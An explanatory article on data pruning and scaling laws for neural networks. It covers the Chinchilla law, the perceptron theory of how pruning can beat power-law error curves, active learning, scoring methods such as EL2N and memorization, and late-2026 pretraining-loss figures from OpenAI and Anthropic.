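# Data pruning, task-relevant pretraining data, and when more unlabelled data stops helping

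## How error falls as training data grows

Data pruning ranks the examples available for training a neural network by some score and discards part of them before training begins. It aims to match the same performance with fewer examples, or to improve performance with the same number. Filtering is the same operation on data gathered from the web, and a related practice selects data for its relevance to a subject or task. Developers use these methods because neural networks improve slowly as their training data grows, and because they suspect that much of the data they collect adds very little.

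Most of that data goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, before anyone adapts the model to a particular job. Pretraining is usually self-supervised, meaning that the targets come from the data itself instead of from human labels. In text, the target is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate", which is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for 1%. The average loss over all tokens is called the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity, and is measured in nats. With photographs, the training procedure can cover part of the picture, such as a dog's muzzle, and score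 the model on how closely its guess matches the missing pixels.

A downstream task is a job that people use a pretrained model for or test it on, such as answering questions about a contract or sorting the photographs in ImageNet, a standard benchmark, into categories. Performance is usually measured by error, the share of answers that are wrong.

### The power law

Loss on held-out text falls along a smooth curve as models and datasets grow, and the curve keeps its shape over many orders of magnitude. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. The most familiar one, the Chinchilla law, goes back to work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, write it as

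L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the final loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens. The remaining letters are constants, which researchers fit to many small training runs in order to forecast a large one. E is a floor. What came before rarely settles the next word completely, and no amount of training removes that uncertainty. A/N^α is the cost of a model too small to represent all the patterns in the language. B/D^β is the cost of too little data, and its exponent β governs how fast more data brings that cost down. The law assumes that every token is new to the model; other laws cover repeated data.

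Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, a total written as C. A model of one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. For a fixed C, a larger model means less data, and loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. At that point, one per cent more parameters and one per cent more data would reduce loss equally. If N and D are chosen this way as C grows, the loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Because αβ/(α+β) is smaller than either α or β, loss falls even more slowly with compute than it does with data when the model is already large enough.

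Loss falls slowly as training data grows. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) cites an exponent of 0.095 for a large language model limited by data rather than by parameters or compute. If we ignore the floor, loss is proportional to D^−0.095, so ten times the data multiplies the loss by 10^−0.095, or about 0.8. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.095) times the data, or about 1,500 times.

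In the measurements behind that exponent, a tenfold increase in data reduced the loss from about 3.4 nats to 2.8. Nats are logarithmic, so a drop of 0.6 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose by a factor of about 1.8. Other fields show the same pattern with different exponents. Sorscher and colleagues report exponents from 0.35 to 0.48 for machine translation, where four to seven times the data would halve the loss. For large vision models, they note that going from one billion pretraining images to three billion added only a few percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet.

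### Why small exponents suggest redundant examples

Under a power law, each new example lowers the loss by less than the one before. With the exponent of 0.095 and no floor, once the dataset has grown tenfold, a new example lowers the loss by only about 8% as much as one did before. Sorscher and colleagues take this as a sign that many examples are highly redundant, since the model could already predict most of what a random draw from a large pool adds. They make this precise for a perceptron, a very simple network that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Each randomly chosen example rules out some of the boundaries still compatible with the data, and the information gained per example decays as a power of the number already seen. If someone could pick out the examples that still rule out boundaries, the rest would be unnecessary.

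The inference is reasonable but not a proof, for two reasons. The first is that the loss has a floor, set by uncertainty in the language itself, which no selection of examples can remove. Fitting a plain power law to a loss with a floor gives an exponent that is too small. The slope on a logarithmic plot equals β multiplied by the share of the total loss that is due to limited data, so a true β of 0.3 looks like 0.1 if that share is a third. Part of the apparent flatness therefore comes from the floor.

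The other reason is geometric. Several theoretical works cited by Sorscher and colleagues trace the exponent to the number of dimensions along which the data varies. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many examples, so the exponent can be small even when no two examples are near-copies. Experiments are needed to determine whether a useful ranking exists.

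### What "beating the power law" can mean

The weakest sense is a constant saving, where selected data reaches the same loss as, say, ten times as much random data at every scale. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the line of loss above the floor moves sideways and keeps its slope. This can save a great deal of money, but with an exponent of 0.095, halving the loss above the floor still takes 1,500 times more data, although the starting dataset is smaller.

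A larger exponent makes the line steeper, so the advantage over random data grows with scale. If selection doubled the exponent to 0.19, the loss would still follow a power law, but halving it would take about 38 times the data, far less than at the original exponent.

The strongest sense is that error falls faster than any power of the number of training examples, as in exponential decay. Under exponential decay, each halving of the error takes the same number of additional examples, so if the first halving takes a million, the tenth does too. Sorscher and colleagues derive such a fall in theory, provided the share of examples kept shrinks as the pool grows.

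Experiments often cannot distinguish these cases, because a comparison at a single scale yields only a ratio. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a publicly known model recipe and a public text corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small language models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10^19 operations, the improvement in corpora gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, meaning that models trained on the newer data needed a twelfth of the compute to reach the same score. Better model recipes gave a multiplier of 3.7. The gain from data came from broader collection as well as better filtering. But a multiplier of twelve at one budget could reflect a constant saving, a better exponent, or an advantage that fades as models grow. Distinguishing between them requires measuring the gap at a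 series of budgets.

### Counting the cost

The saving from pruning in the same experiment can also look large or modest depending on what the horizontal axis measures. Papers on pruning usually count the examples kept, since the final model trains on these. They could instead count all the examples in the original pool, which had to be collected before pruning, or the total compute, including the compute used to score the examples.

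Scoring the data uses some of the compute that pruning saves. Suppose a developer keeps D tokens, a tenth of a pool, and the resulting model is as good as one trained on all of it. For a model with N parameters, training on the kept tokens takes 6ND operations, compared with 60ND for the whole pool. Scoring the pool means running a model over all 10D tokens, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. If the scoring model is as large as the final one, this adds 20ND, so the total is 26ND and compute falls by a factor of 2.3 instead of 10. Using a scoring model with a hundredth of the parameters, or reusing one set of scores for many training runs, restores most of the tenfold saving, but the developer still needs the whole pool to select from.

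Whether error is plotted against the number of examples kept or the size of the pool they were chosen from matters most for claims about exponential improvement. If each halving of the error requires a thousand more kept examples and a pool twice as large, the error falls exponentially with the number of examples kept, but follows a power law with an exponent of one in the size of the pool. The exponential result of Sorscher and colleagues concerns the number of examples kept after pruning. They also found that the best earlier scores for ranking ImageNet examples took the most compute and needed a label for every image.

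The right count depends on what is scarce. If an expert must label each training example, and the pruning score needs no labels, the number of examples kept is a fair measure of expense. For a language with little written text, the pool is the limit, and discarding nine tenths of it is a serious loss. A laboratory with more web text than it can process will care about total compute.

### Pretraining loss in late 2026

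The published record fitted the picture of slow improvement for most of the period since 2022, but that changed in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's own figures. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a predictor on a very large corpus, and proposes the predictor's loss as a common yardstick for AI developers. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed held-out set from its own codebase. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives 0.876 for GPT-4.5, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model.

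The evaluation organisation METR analysed the series within two days. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The factor is uncertain; 机器之心 puts METR's range at roughly 4 to 10.

Anthropic followed in December with a similarly shaped curve, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to figures in 机器之心, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in 2023 to 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models in 2024 and early 2025, then to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an internal model of November 2026. The two companies' loss values are not comparable, because loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens.

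*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions three reasons for caution about the OpenAI series: the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the held-out set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is an artefact of measurement. The blog's author doubts Ord's suspicion, and a similar bend in Anthropic's separate measurements makes a pure artefact less likely.

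None of this refutes the power law, because the plot's horizontal axis is time rather than training data. The Chinchilla formula relates loss to data and parameters for one way of training, while a company may change its data, methods and budget together over time. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training compute, but that still would not separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms.

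So we cannot tell from the curves alone how much of the faster fall is due to data, and most of the proposed explanations involve other factors. In a comment on METR's analysis, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing capacity in quick succession. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability. Data could still have contributed, because OpenAI's test material is code, and Raschka names the share of code in the training mix as the sort of choice that may bring gains. A larger share would probably lower the loss on held-out code even if the model improved at nothing else.

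Pretraining loss also doesn't fully predict performance on downstream tasks. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but it also scored lower on Anthropic's composite index of benchmarks, 137 against 149. The three Sonnet models with equal loss scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Kaplan attributes these differences to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers and isn't reflected in pretraining loss.

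Patel and Han's factor of twelve is more direct evidence of how much data contributes, but it comes from public corpora and very small models. They suspect it would be smaller at the size of the leading systems. Poor text takes up capacity that a small model needs, but a large model may have enough to fit that text and still learn from the rest. A developer who filters hard enough will also run out of fresh text and have to repeat what is left.

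## The theory that pruning can beat the power law

Suppose that points land at random on a line from 0 to 1, and that those to the left of a hidden cut are labelled "minus" and those to the right "plus". A learner that sees n labelled points can sensibly guess that the cut is halfway between the last minus and the first plus. Each of these two points lies about 1/n from the cut on average, but they lie on opposite sides, so their distances partly cancel and the midpoint misses the cut by about 1/(2n). New points also land at random, so the share of them that the learner mislabels equals the size of the miss. The expected error is 0.05% with a thousand points and 0.005% with ten thousand, which is a power law with an exponent of one.

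The guess depends on only two of the 1,000 points. A learner given only those two would make the same guess and have the same error, so a developer could discard the other 998. But the error is still 1/(2n), where n is the number of points in the full pool, so halving it requires doubling the pool.

Keeping a fixed fraction of the points reduces the error only by a constant factor compared with the same number of random points. If the developer keeps the m = n/10 points nearest the cut, the error is still 1/(2n), which equals 1/(20m). That is a tenth of the error from m random points, however large the pool, but the exponent is still one. To gain more than a constant factor, the developer has to keep a smaller fraction as the pool grows.

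Picking the points nearest the cut also requires some idea of where the cut is, which is what the learner is trying to find out. Suppose the developer ranks the points by their distance from an estimate that is off by 0.05. The points within 0.01 of the estimate all have the same label, so if the developer keeps only those, the cut lies somewhere outside them. To be sure of including both sides of the cut, the developer must keep everything within about 0.05 of the estimate in each direction, which is a tenth of the pool. That fraction stays the same however large the pool is, so the error again falls as 1/(20m).

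A learner can also find the cut by requesting labels one at a time, which is called active learning. In the one-dimensional example in Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, the learner asks for the label of the middle point in an unlabelled pool, rules out the half that cannot contain the cut, and repeats. Ten labels are enough for a thousand points, and twenty for a million. The number of labels grows only with the logarithm of 1/error, but the pool must still grow in proportion to 1/error.

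### Teacher, student and probe

Sorscher and colleagues study the same problem in many dimensions, using the perceptron. A perceptron multiplies each of N input numbers by its own weight, adds up the products, and labels the input by the sign of the total. One perceptron, the teacher, has fixed random weights and supplies the correct labels. Another, the student, learns from P examples. Each example consists of N numbers drawn from a bell curve, together with the teacher's label for them. The student has the same form as the teacher, so there is always a set of weights that would let it label every input correctly.

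Each perceptron's boundary is a flat surface through the origin, perpendicular to its weight vector. The student mislabels the inputs that fall between its own boundary and the teacher's, so its test error is the angle between the two weight vectors divided by 180 degrees. At an angle of 18 degrees, the student mislabels 10% of inputs.

Pruning involves a third perceptron, the probe. The theory models a developer who trains the probe briefly on the pool and uses it to compute each example's margin, which is its distance from the probe's boundary. Examples with smaller margins count as harder. The developer keeps a fraction f of the pool, usually the hardest examples, and trains a new student on them from scratch until it separates the two classes with the widest possible gap. The hardest tenth of the pool consists of the inputs within about 0.13 standard deviations of the probe's boundary.

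A perceptron with more weights needs proportionally more examples, so Sorscher and colleagues measured data in examples per weight. The pool contains p = P/N examples per weight, and keeping a fraction f of it leaves k = fp. They calculated the student's test error from p, f and the angle θ between probe and teacher, using the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for finding the typical behaviour of very large systems. The calculation is not a rigorous proof, but the formulas closely matched simulations of perceptrons with 200 weights, at kept fractions from 10% to 100%.

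The mathematics makes an important simplification by treating the probe as a random direction at angle θ from the teacher, rather than training it. This makes θ a clean measure of how good the score is, but leaves out the training needed to obtain the score.

### Results with a perfect score

When θ is zero, the probe coincides with the teacher and every margin is correct. Randomly chosen data then gives an error proportional to 1/k, as on the line. If the developer always keeps the hardest fraction f of the examples, the error falls exponentially at first but then becomes proportional to 1/k again, whatever the value of f.

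Zhang and Du (2025), in *Data Curation Through the Lens of Spectral Dynamics*, reach a similar conclusion from a different model. They treat what a network must learn as a series of patterns whose strength falls off as a power law, and the network learns the strongest first. A pruning rule that stays the same throughout training can multiply these strengths by at most a constant, so it can speed up learning for a while but cannot improve the exponent. Their proof is only a sketch, but this part follows directly from the bound. The limit does not apply when the fraction kept shrinks towards zero, because keeping a fraction f multiplies the weight of each kept example by 1/f, which then grows without limit. Zhang and Du add that a rule that changed during training, always dropping what the network had already learned, could in principle improve the exponent, but it would need exact knowledge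 of the network's progress.

Sorscher and colleagues get their exponential result by letting f shrink. A developer can arrive at 100 examples by keeping half of a pool of 200 or a hundredth of a pool of 10,000. For each k, Sorscher and colleagues found the combination of pool size and f that gives the lowest error. With these combinations, the error falls at least exponentially in k. The best f gets steadily smaller as k grows, so each increase in k uses a larger pool and prunes it harder.

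When the pool is small, however, keeping the hardest examples gives a higher error than choosing at random, and it is better to keep the easiest. This does not happen on the line, where distant points are always useless. In many dimensions, a student with few examples per parameter has very little information about even the general direction of the boundary. Inputs far from the teacher's boundary help to determine that direction because they point strongly along the teacher's weights, while inputs close to the boundary are almost at right angles to the weights and contribute almost nothing.

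The effect is large for a perceptron with 1,000 weights when the developer keeps 100 examples from a pool of 1,000. With so little data, a student trained for the widest gap behaves much like one that reverses the sign of the inputs labelled minus and then adds up all the inputs. That simpler student's error would be about 42% with 100 random examples, 32% with the 100 easiest, and 49% with the 100 hardest, which is barely better than guessing.

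Once data is plentiful, the student already has the general direction, and hard examples are better for correcting the small errors that remain. Between these extremes, Sorscher and colleagues find that it is best to keep examples within a band of intermediate margins, which moves from easy to hard as k grows. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) extends the theory to any rule that depends only on the size of the margin, including keeping the easiest or the hardest examples.

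The calculation of the best band implies that the student can recover the teacher perfectly from any number of examples per parameter, if the developer selects examples that all have exactly the same, well-chosen margin. Sorscher and colleagues consider this unimportant in practice because it requires an infinite pool. But it shows that counting only the examples kept can be misleading, since the problem almost disappears when the size of the pool is ignored.

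### Information per example

Information gain explains the exponential fall. Each example rules out some of the students that agree with every earlier label, and the information gained, in nats, is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the remaining set shrinks.

On the line, after n random points, the gap that must contain the cut is about 2/n wide. The next random point has only about a 2/n chance of landing in that gap, and the learner gains nothing if it lands elsewhere. For the perceptron, the information per random example similarly falls in proportion to 1/p. But if the developer keeps only the hardest examples from an ever larger pool, the new examples continue to be ones that the remaining students classify differently. Sorscher and colleagues show that the information gained per example then approaches 1 nat instead of zero.

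A steady gain produces an exponential fall because the remaining students fill a region in N dimensions, whose volume shrinks roughly as the Nth power of the error. N examples at 1 nat each therefore divide the error by about 2.7. At that rate, cutting the error of a perceptron with 1,000 weights from 1% to 0.1% would take about 2,300 more examples. With random data, it would take ten times as many examples as the student already had.

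Cui, Saglietti and Zdeborová (2019) explain in *Large Deviations for the Perceptron Model and Consequences for Active Learning* that, with two possible labels, choosing an example without knowing its label can at best halve the set of remaining students. This limits the gain to one bit, or 0.69 nats, per example. Selection that uses the labels can remove more than half, so this limit does not rule out a gain of one nat, about 1.44 bits.

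A perfect score contains this kind of knowledge because it measures distance from the teacher's own boundary. Normally, if most of the remaining students agree on a label, they are probably right, and confirming it rules out few of them. But for an input on the teacher's boundary, either label is equally likely, whatever the majority predicts. Half the time the label contradicts the majority, which rules out most of the remaining students at once. In the formula of Sorscher and colleagues, the gain under extreme pruning starts at 0.69 nats for an untrained student and rises to 1 nat as the student approaches the teacher. They find that the error falls somewhat faster than exponentially, and they also attribute this to the selection giving the student information about the teacher that was already in the probe.

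### When the probe is imperfect

If θ is greater than zero, the hardest examples lie near the probe's boundary instead of the teacher's. An input's distance from the teacher's boundary has two parts. The first is its distance from the probe's boundary, multiplied by cos θ. The second is its position along another direction, multiplied by sin θ, and pruning leaves that position random. Harder pruning shrinks only the first part towards zero, so the typical distance of the kept examples from the teacher's boundary never falls below sin θ, however few the developer keeps. That minimum is 0.17 standard deviations at 10 degrees and 0.34 at 20.

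Once the student's error is small compared with that distance, most of the kept examples miss the region still in doubt, so the information per example drops towards zero and the power law returns. Sorscher and colleagues calculate that, for large pools, keeping less than 24% of the data brings no further gain when the probe is 10 degrees from the teacher. At 20 degrees the minimum is 46%. These figures come from an approximate argument. Each is the fraction at which the examples kept by a perfect score would be at the smallest distance from the teacher's boundary that the probe's imperfect score can achieve. For small angles the minimum fraction is proportional to θ, just as the developer on the line had to keep a window twice as wide as the error in the estimate.

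Probes like these classify fairly well, with error rates of 5.6% at 10 degrees and 11.1% at 20. The minimum useful fraction is therefore a little over four times the probe's error rate. By the same formula, pruning a pool to 1% without waste requires a probe with an error rate of about 0.23%. The lasting benefit is also modest. Even if the 24% kept at 10 degrees carried all the information in the pool, the student would still need about a quarter as many examples as with random data, and almost half as many at 20 degrees. Only a perfect probe prevents the power law from returning, though a better one postpones it, as Sorscher and colleagues also saw in an image-classifying network.

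### The cost of the pool and the probe

The error falls exponentially with the number of examples kept, but not with the size of the pool. Cui and colleagues study the same perceptron with a pool of fixed size. Any student that fits the whole pool also fits every subset of it, so no subset can narrow the set of possible students more than the whole pool does. When the student uses the whole pool, their measure of the remaining uncertainty, which tracks the test error, falls only as 1/p. A well-chosen subset gets close to that limit, and the number of examples per weight it needs grows only as the logarithm of p. In simulations with 2,000 weights and three pool examples per weight, their selection algorithm nearly halved the uncertainty with each N labels until it reached the limit set by the pool.

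So the perceptron resembles binary search on the line. For N more kept examples to divide the error by 2.7, the pool must also become about 2.7 times larger. The saving in labels is real and does not depend on the replica method. Balcan and Long (2012) proved that, for a wide class of data distributions that includes the bell curve, an efficient active learner needs exponentially fewer labels than any learner that takes them at random.

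The case that pruning saves compute is weaker. Sorscher and colleagues found that the time to train the final perceptron grows in proportion to k, and concluded that pruning can save exponentially on compute as well. But they timed only the final training run, not training the probe or scoring the pool. Every example in the pool needs a score, and the pool has to grow in proportion to 1/error. For a model that a developer trains once, total compute therefore follows a power law with an exponent no better than with random data. The exponential saving applies to any later models trained on the same kept set. For this reason, Sorscher and colleagues propose "foundation datasets", which developers would prune once and use to train many models.

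The probe is a more awkward requirement. The error keeps falling exponentially only if θ keeps shrinking, and θ divided by 180 degrees is the probe's own error rate. A developer with a good enough probe therefore already has a classifier about as good as the one the pruned data is meant to produce.

In the example on the line, suppose the labels used to train the probe count towards the learner's total. The learner first labels m random points, which leaves a gap about 2/m wide, and then labels every point inside the gap, about 2n/m of them in a pool of n. For a pool of a million points, the total is smallest when each stage uses about 1,400 labels. These 2,800 labels give the same error as labelling all million points. The error falls as the inverse square of the number of labels, so it still follows a power law, with an exponent of two. Adding more stages raises the exponent further, and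 choosing afresh after every label amounts to binary search, which reduces the error exponentially. Exponential improvement therefore depends on updating the score repeatedly or getting a nearly perfect one from elsewhere.

Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, apply this accounting to linear classifiers in many dimensions. The learner has a fixed number of labels. It uses some on a random sample to train the probe and the rest on examples that the probe selects, then trains the final classifier on all of them. Cui and Lu prove formulas for the resulting error without the replica method. Using too few labels to train the probe leads to poor selections, while using too many leaves few for the selected examples, so the error is lowest at a split in between. They found the same U-shaped error curve when diagnosing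 pneumonia from chest X-rays with logistic regression, a linear method.

Their results also limit the advice to keep easy examples when data is scarce. With one pool example per parameter and a perfect score that used none of the label budget, keeping the easy examples beat keeping the hard ones. When the probe's labels counted toward the budget, keeping the easy examples was consistently worse. A probe trained on so little data points in the wrong direction, and training on the examples farthest from its boundary biases the final classifier in the same direction. The advice therefore holds only if a good score is available from another source, such as a model already trained on other data.

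### From perceptrons to other models

Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, analyse a broader range of models, using a "surrogate" as the probe. They confirm that easy examples are better in some high-dimensional problems, but find cases where a mild preference for hard examples helps and keeping only the very hardest fails badly. In their view, measuring difficulty by distance from a boundary is fairly specific to two-class problems and particular kinds of data.

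Kolossov and colleagues also find that a better surrogate does not always select better data. When they selected from about 34,000 images, surrogates trained on 14,720 other images and surrogates trained on only 1,472 led to about the same final error. This seems to conflict with the perceptron theory, in which the benefit of pruning depends heavily on the quality of the probe. The likely explanation is that they were interested in keeping a substantial share of the data, and a rough score may be good enough for that. In the perceptron theory, the score needs to be most accurate when the kept fraction approaches zero.

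Perceptrons are also unusually favourable to selection, because a boundary through the origin always divides the inputs into two equal halves. Dasgupta gives a less favourable example, in which the points lie on a circle and all are positive except those in one small slice containing a share ε of the data. The slice could be in any of about 1/ε places, and a label from one place reveals almost nothing about the others. Even if the learner chooses which points to label, it needs about 1/ε labels to find the slice, which is no better than random sampling. A perfect score would still pick out the points at the edges of the slice, but the learner couldn't obtain such a score without first finding the slice. Rare categories in real datasets may be closer to this case than to the perceptron.

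The power law that pruning beats in this theory is also much steeper than the one for language models, with an exponent of 1 rather than 0.095. The perceptron has only one boundary to locate, and random data is inefficient because so little of it lies near that boundary. If loss on text falls slowly because language contains very many separate patterns, many of them rare, then dropping redundant documents helps only to the extent that the pool contains the rare patterns. Some real labels are also wrong, and pruning that keeps the most difficult examples will tend to keep the mislabelled ones.

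## Scoring examples, and what pruning achieved on images

Photographs have no teacher whose boundary would give each image's true margin, so researchers rank images by proxies for difficulty. Most of these proxies are based on how networks behave during training. Computing them takes anywhere from one pass over the images with an existing model to thousands of training runs.

### How the scores work

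One of the simplest scores, EL2N, measures how wrong a network is about an image early in training. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, introduced it for networks that sort images into categories. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the network gives to the categories, and y is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others, then

EL2N = √[(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + …]

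Suppose a network that distinguishes cats, dogs and horses has made a few passes over its training data and gives these probabilities for four invented photographs:

| Photograph | Label | Cat | Dog | Horse | EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat facing the camera | cat | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Dog on a lawn | dog | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Cat half hidden by a blanket | cat | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
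| Dog with the wrong label | cat | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.31 |

For the half-hidden cat, the differences are −0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Their squares sum to 0.42, whose square root is 0.65. A developer who keeps the harder half of these photographs keeps both the half-hidden cat, which may help the network learn, and the mislabelled dog, which will train it towards a wrong answer. Another network with different starting weights might give the half-hidden cat probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for a score of 0.37. Paul and colleagues averaged the scores of ten networks, because using a single network's scores produced worse subsets.

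EL2N approximates how strongly each example pushes the network's weights at a given training step. The size of that push limits how much removing the example could change the loss on any other example. An example with a low score therefore can't matter much at that step, but one with a high score may not matter either, because the pushes from different examples can cancel out.

Paul and colleagues dropped half of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, without losing accuracy. When they kept only 40%, the best subset left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, and more when they had scrambled some of the labels. They also reported that a related score worked before any training, but withdrew the claim after Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, traced the result to a software bug.

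EL2N scoring can take as many epochs (full passes over the data) as training the final network. To score CIFAR-10, Sorscher and colleagues trained ten networks for 20 epochs each, or 200 in total, and then trained a final network for 200 epochs.

Forgetting counts require one long training run. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) checked each image whenever it came up in training and counted how often the network went from classifying it correctly to misclassifying it. The sequence right, wrong, right, right, wrong counts as two. Images that the network never learns rank as the hardest. On CIFAR-10, 31% of images had a count of zero in all five runs, and dropping the least-forgotten 30% of the dataset left accuracy about the same. The ranking used 200 epochs of training, but was already fairly close to final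 after 25.

The memorization score takes by far the most compute. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured how much more often networks label an image correctly if it was in their training set. If 95% of the networks that trained on a photograph get it right, but only 20% of the others do, its score is 0.75. Leaving out one image at a time would take millions of runs, so they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet. Each image was in the training set for about 1,400 networks and left out for about 600. This took about as much compute as 1,400 training runs on the full dataset. Removing the 32% of images that scored at least 0.3 lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images.

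Another approach is to keep the images on which several networks disagree. Chitta, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Training Data Subset Search with Ensemble Active Learning*, tried several measures of disagreement. One is the uncertainty of the networks' average prediction minus the average uncertainty of their individual predictions. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 100% and another gives "dog" 100%, the result is 0.69 nats. If both give each label 50%, the result is zero, because their predictions are the same. To get hundreds of networks without training each one separately, Chitta and colleagues reused copies saved at different points in a few training runs. Running 100 copies over the pool still takes about as much computation as 33 epochs of training. Their network was half a percentage point more accurate when trained on 80% of ImageNet than when trained on all of it.

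Sorscher and colleagues wanted a score that needed no labels or special training runs. They used SwAV, a self-supervised network trained on ImageNet, to convert each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar images have embeddings that are close together. They grouped the embeddings into 1,000 clusters and scored each image by the angle between its embedding and the nearest cluster centre. Typical images lie close to a centre and are pruned first. The number of clusters mattered little, except that with only one cluster, training on the selected 80% of ImageNet gave lower accuracy than training on a random 80%. If the embedding model is already available, scoring takes one pass over the images plus the clustering.

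### Error curves on three datasets

Sorscher and colleagues used these scores to test whether their perceptron results carry over to ordinary image classifiers. They ranked the images in CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house-number digits from street photographs) by EL2N, and those in ImageNet by memorization. For each dataset, they varied the size of the starting pool and the fraction of the hardest images they kept, and trained a new network on every combination.

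The results followed the predicted pattern on all three datasets. Keeping the hardest images did worse than choosing at random when the pool was small and better when it was large. With a fixed kept fraction, error eventually fell at about the same rate as with random data. But the lowest error for each number of kept images, across all combinations of pool size and kept fraction, fell faster than the power law fitted to random data. This faster improvement appeared with the larger pools and heavier pruning.

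The evidence is most detailed for SVHN, where Sorscher and colleagues trained another 300 networks close to the line of lowest errors. An exponential curve fitted that line much better than a power law. The result also depended on the quality of the score. Error fell below a power law when the probes were trained for 40 epochs, but not when they were trained for 4. On ImageNet, the departure from a power law was clearest with memorization and weaker with EL2N or cluster distance.

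These curves count images kept, so they don't show how much computation pruning saves. According to the training details for the ImageNet curves, every network trained for the same number of steps, equal to 105 epochs on the full dataset, regardless of how many images it had. Another appendix, however, describes the ImageNet experiments as using a fixed number of epochs. The memorization scores also appear to come from Feldman and Zhang's networks, which had trained on samples of the whole dataset. If so, even the small starting pools were ranked using information from images outside them, and the probe in the perceptron theory gets similar outside help.

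### What a few points can show about an exponent

Suppose error is 8% with 20,000 images and 4% with 40,000. A power law with an exponent of one fits both points, and so does an exponential that halves the error with every 20,000 images. At 30,000 images, the power law predicts 5.3% and the exponential 5.7%, a gap that variation between training runs could easily hide. At 160,000 images, the predictions are 1% and 0.06%. Telling the two curves apart would require measurements far outside the original range, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, is too small for that.

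Subtracting an estimated error floor can also bend a curve. For SVHN, Sorscher and colleagues subtracted 1.1 percentage points from every error before plotting it. Suppose the true floor is 1.0% and error falls from 1.5% to 1.25% to 1.125% as the data doubles twice. The part above the true floor halves each time, which is a perfect power law. But subtracting 1.1 leaves 0.4, 0.15 and 0.025, which looks like an accelerating fall. Subtracting the same amount from the random-data curve makes the comparison somewhat safer, since that curve should bend too, but the pruned curves reach lower errors, where a mistaken floor distorts the curve more.

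Picking the lowest error among many networks adds a further bias, because some of the selected networks did well by chance. This bias is largest where researchers train the most networks, and on SVHN they trained the most along the line they wanted to measure.

Comparing the fit of several formulas, as Sorscher and colleagues did for SVHN, is better than judging a line by eye. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) applies the same test to models that predict the next item in a sequence, and finds that a power law in the amount of data fits with a squared error 50 to 100 times smaller than an exponential's. A gap that large is persuasive within the measured range, but *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the apparent form of a scaling law may be an artefact of fits that allow too few alternatives. The image experiments establish that well-chosen subsets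 beat random ones of equal size, by a margin that grew with the pool over the sizes tested, but they can't show that error would keep falling exponentially in a pool a hundred times larger.

### Ten scores on ImageNet

Most earlier scores had been validated only on small datasets, so Sorscher and colleagues compared eight published scores and two of their own on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of test images whose correct category is among the network's five best guesses. Training on the full dataset gave 90.8%.

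| How images were chosen | 80% kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 89.9 | 88.2 |
| Memorization | 90.7 | 89.0 |
| Distance to the centre of the image's own category | 90.5 | 88.9 |
| Distance to the nearest cluster centre | 90.5 | 88.5 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 90.3 | 89.4 |
| EL2N, one network | 90.3 | 88.5 |
| EL2N, 20 networks | 89.7 | 88.7 |
| Influence on test images, summed | 90.2 | 88.1 |
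| Influence on test images, largest | 89.8 | 88.1 |
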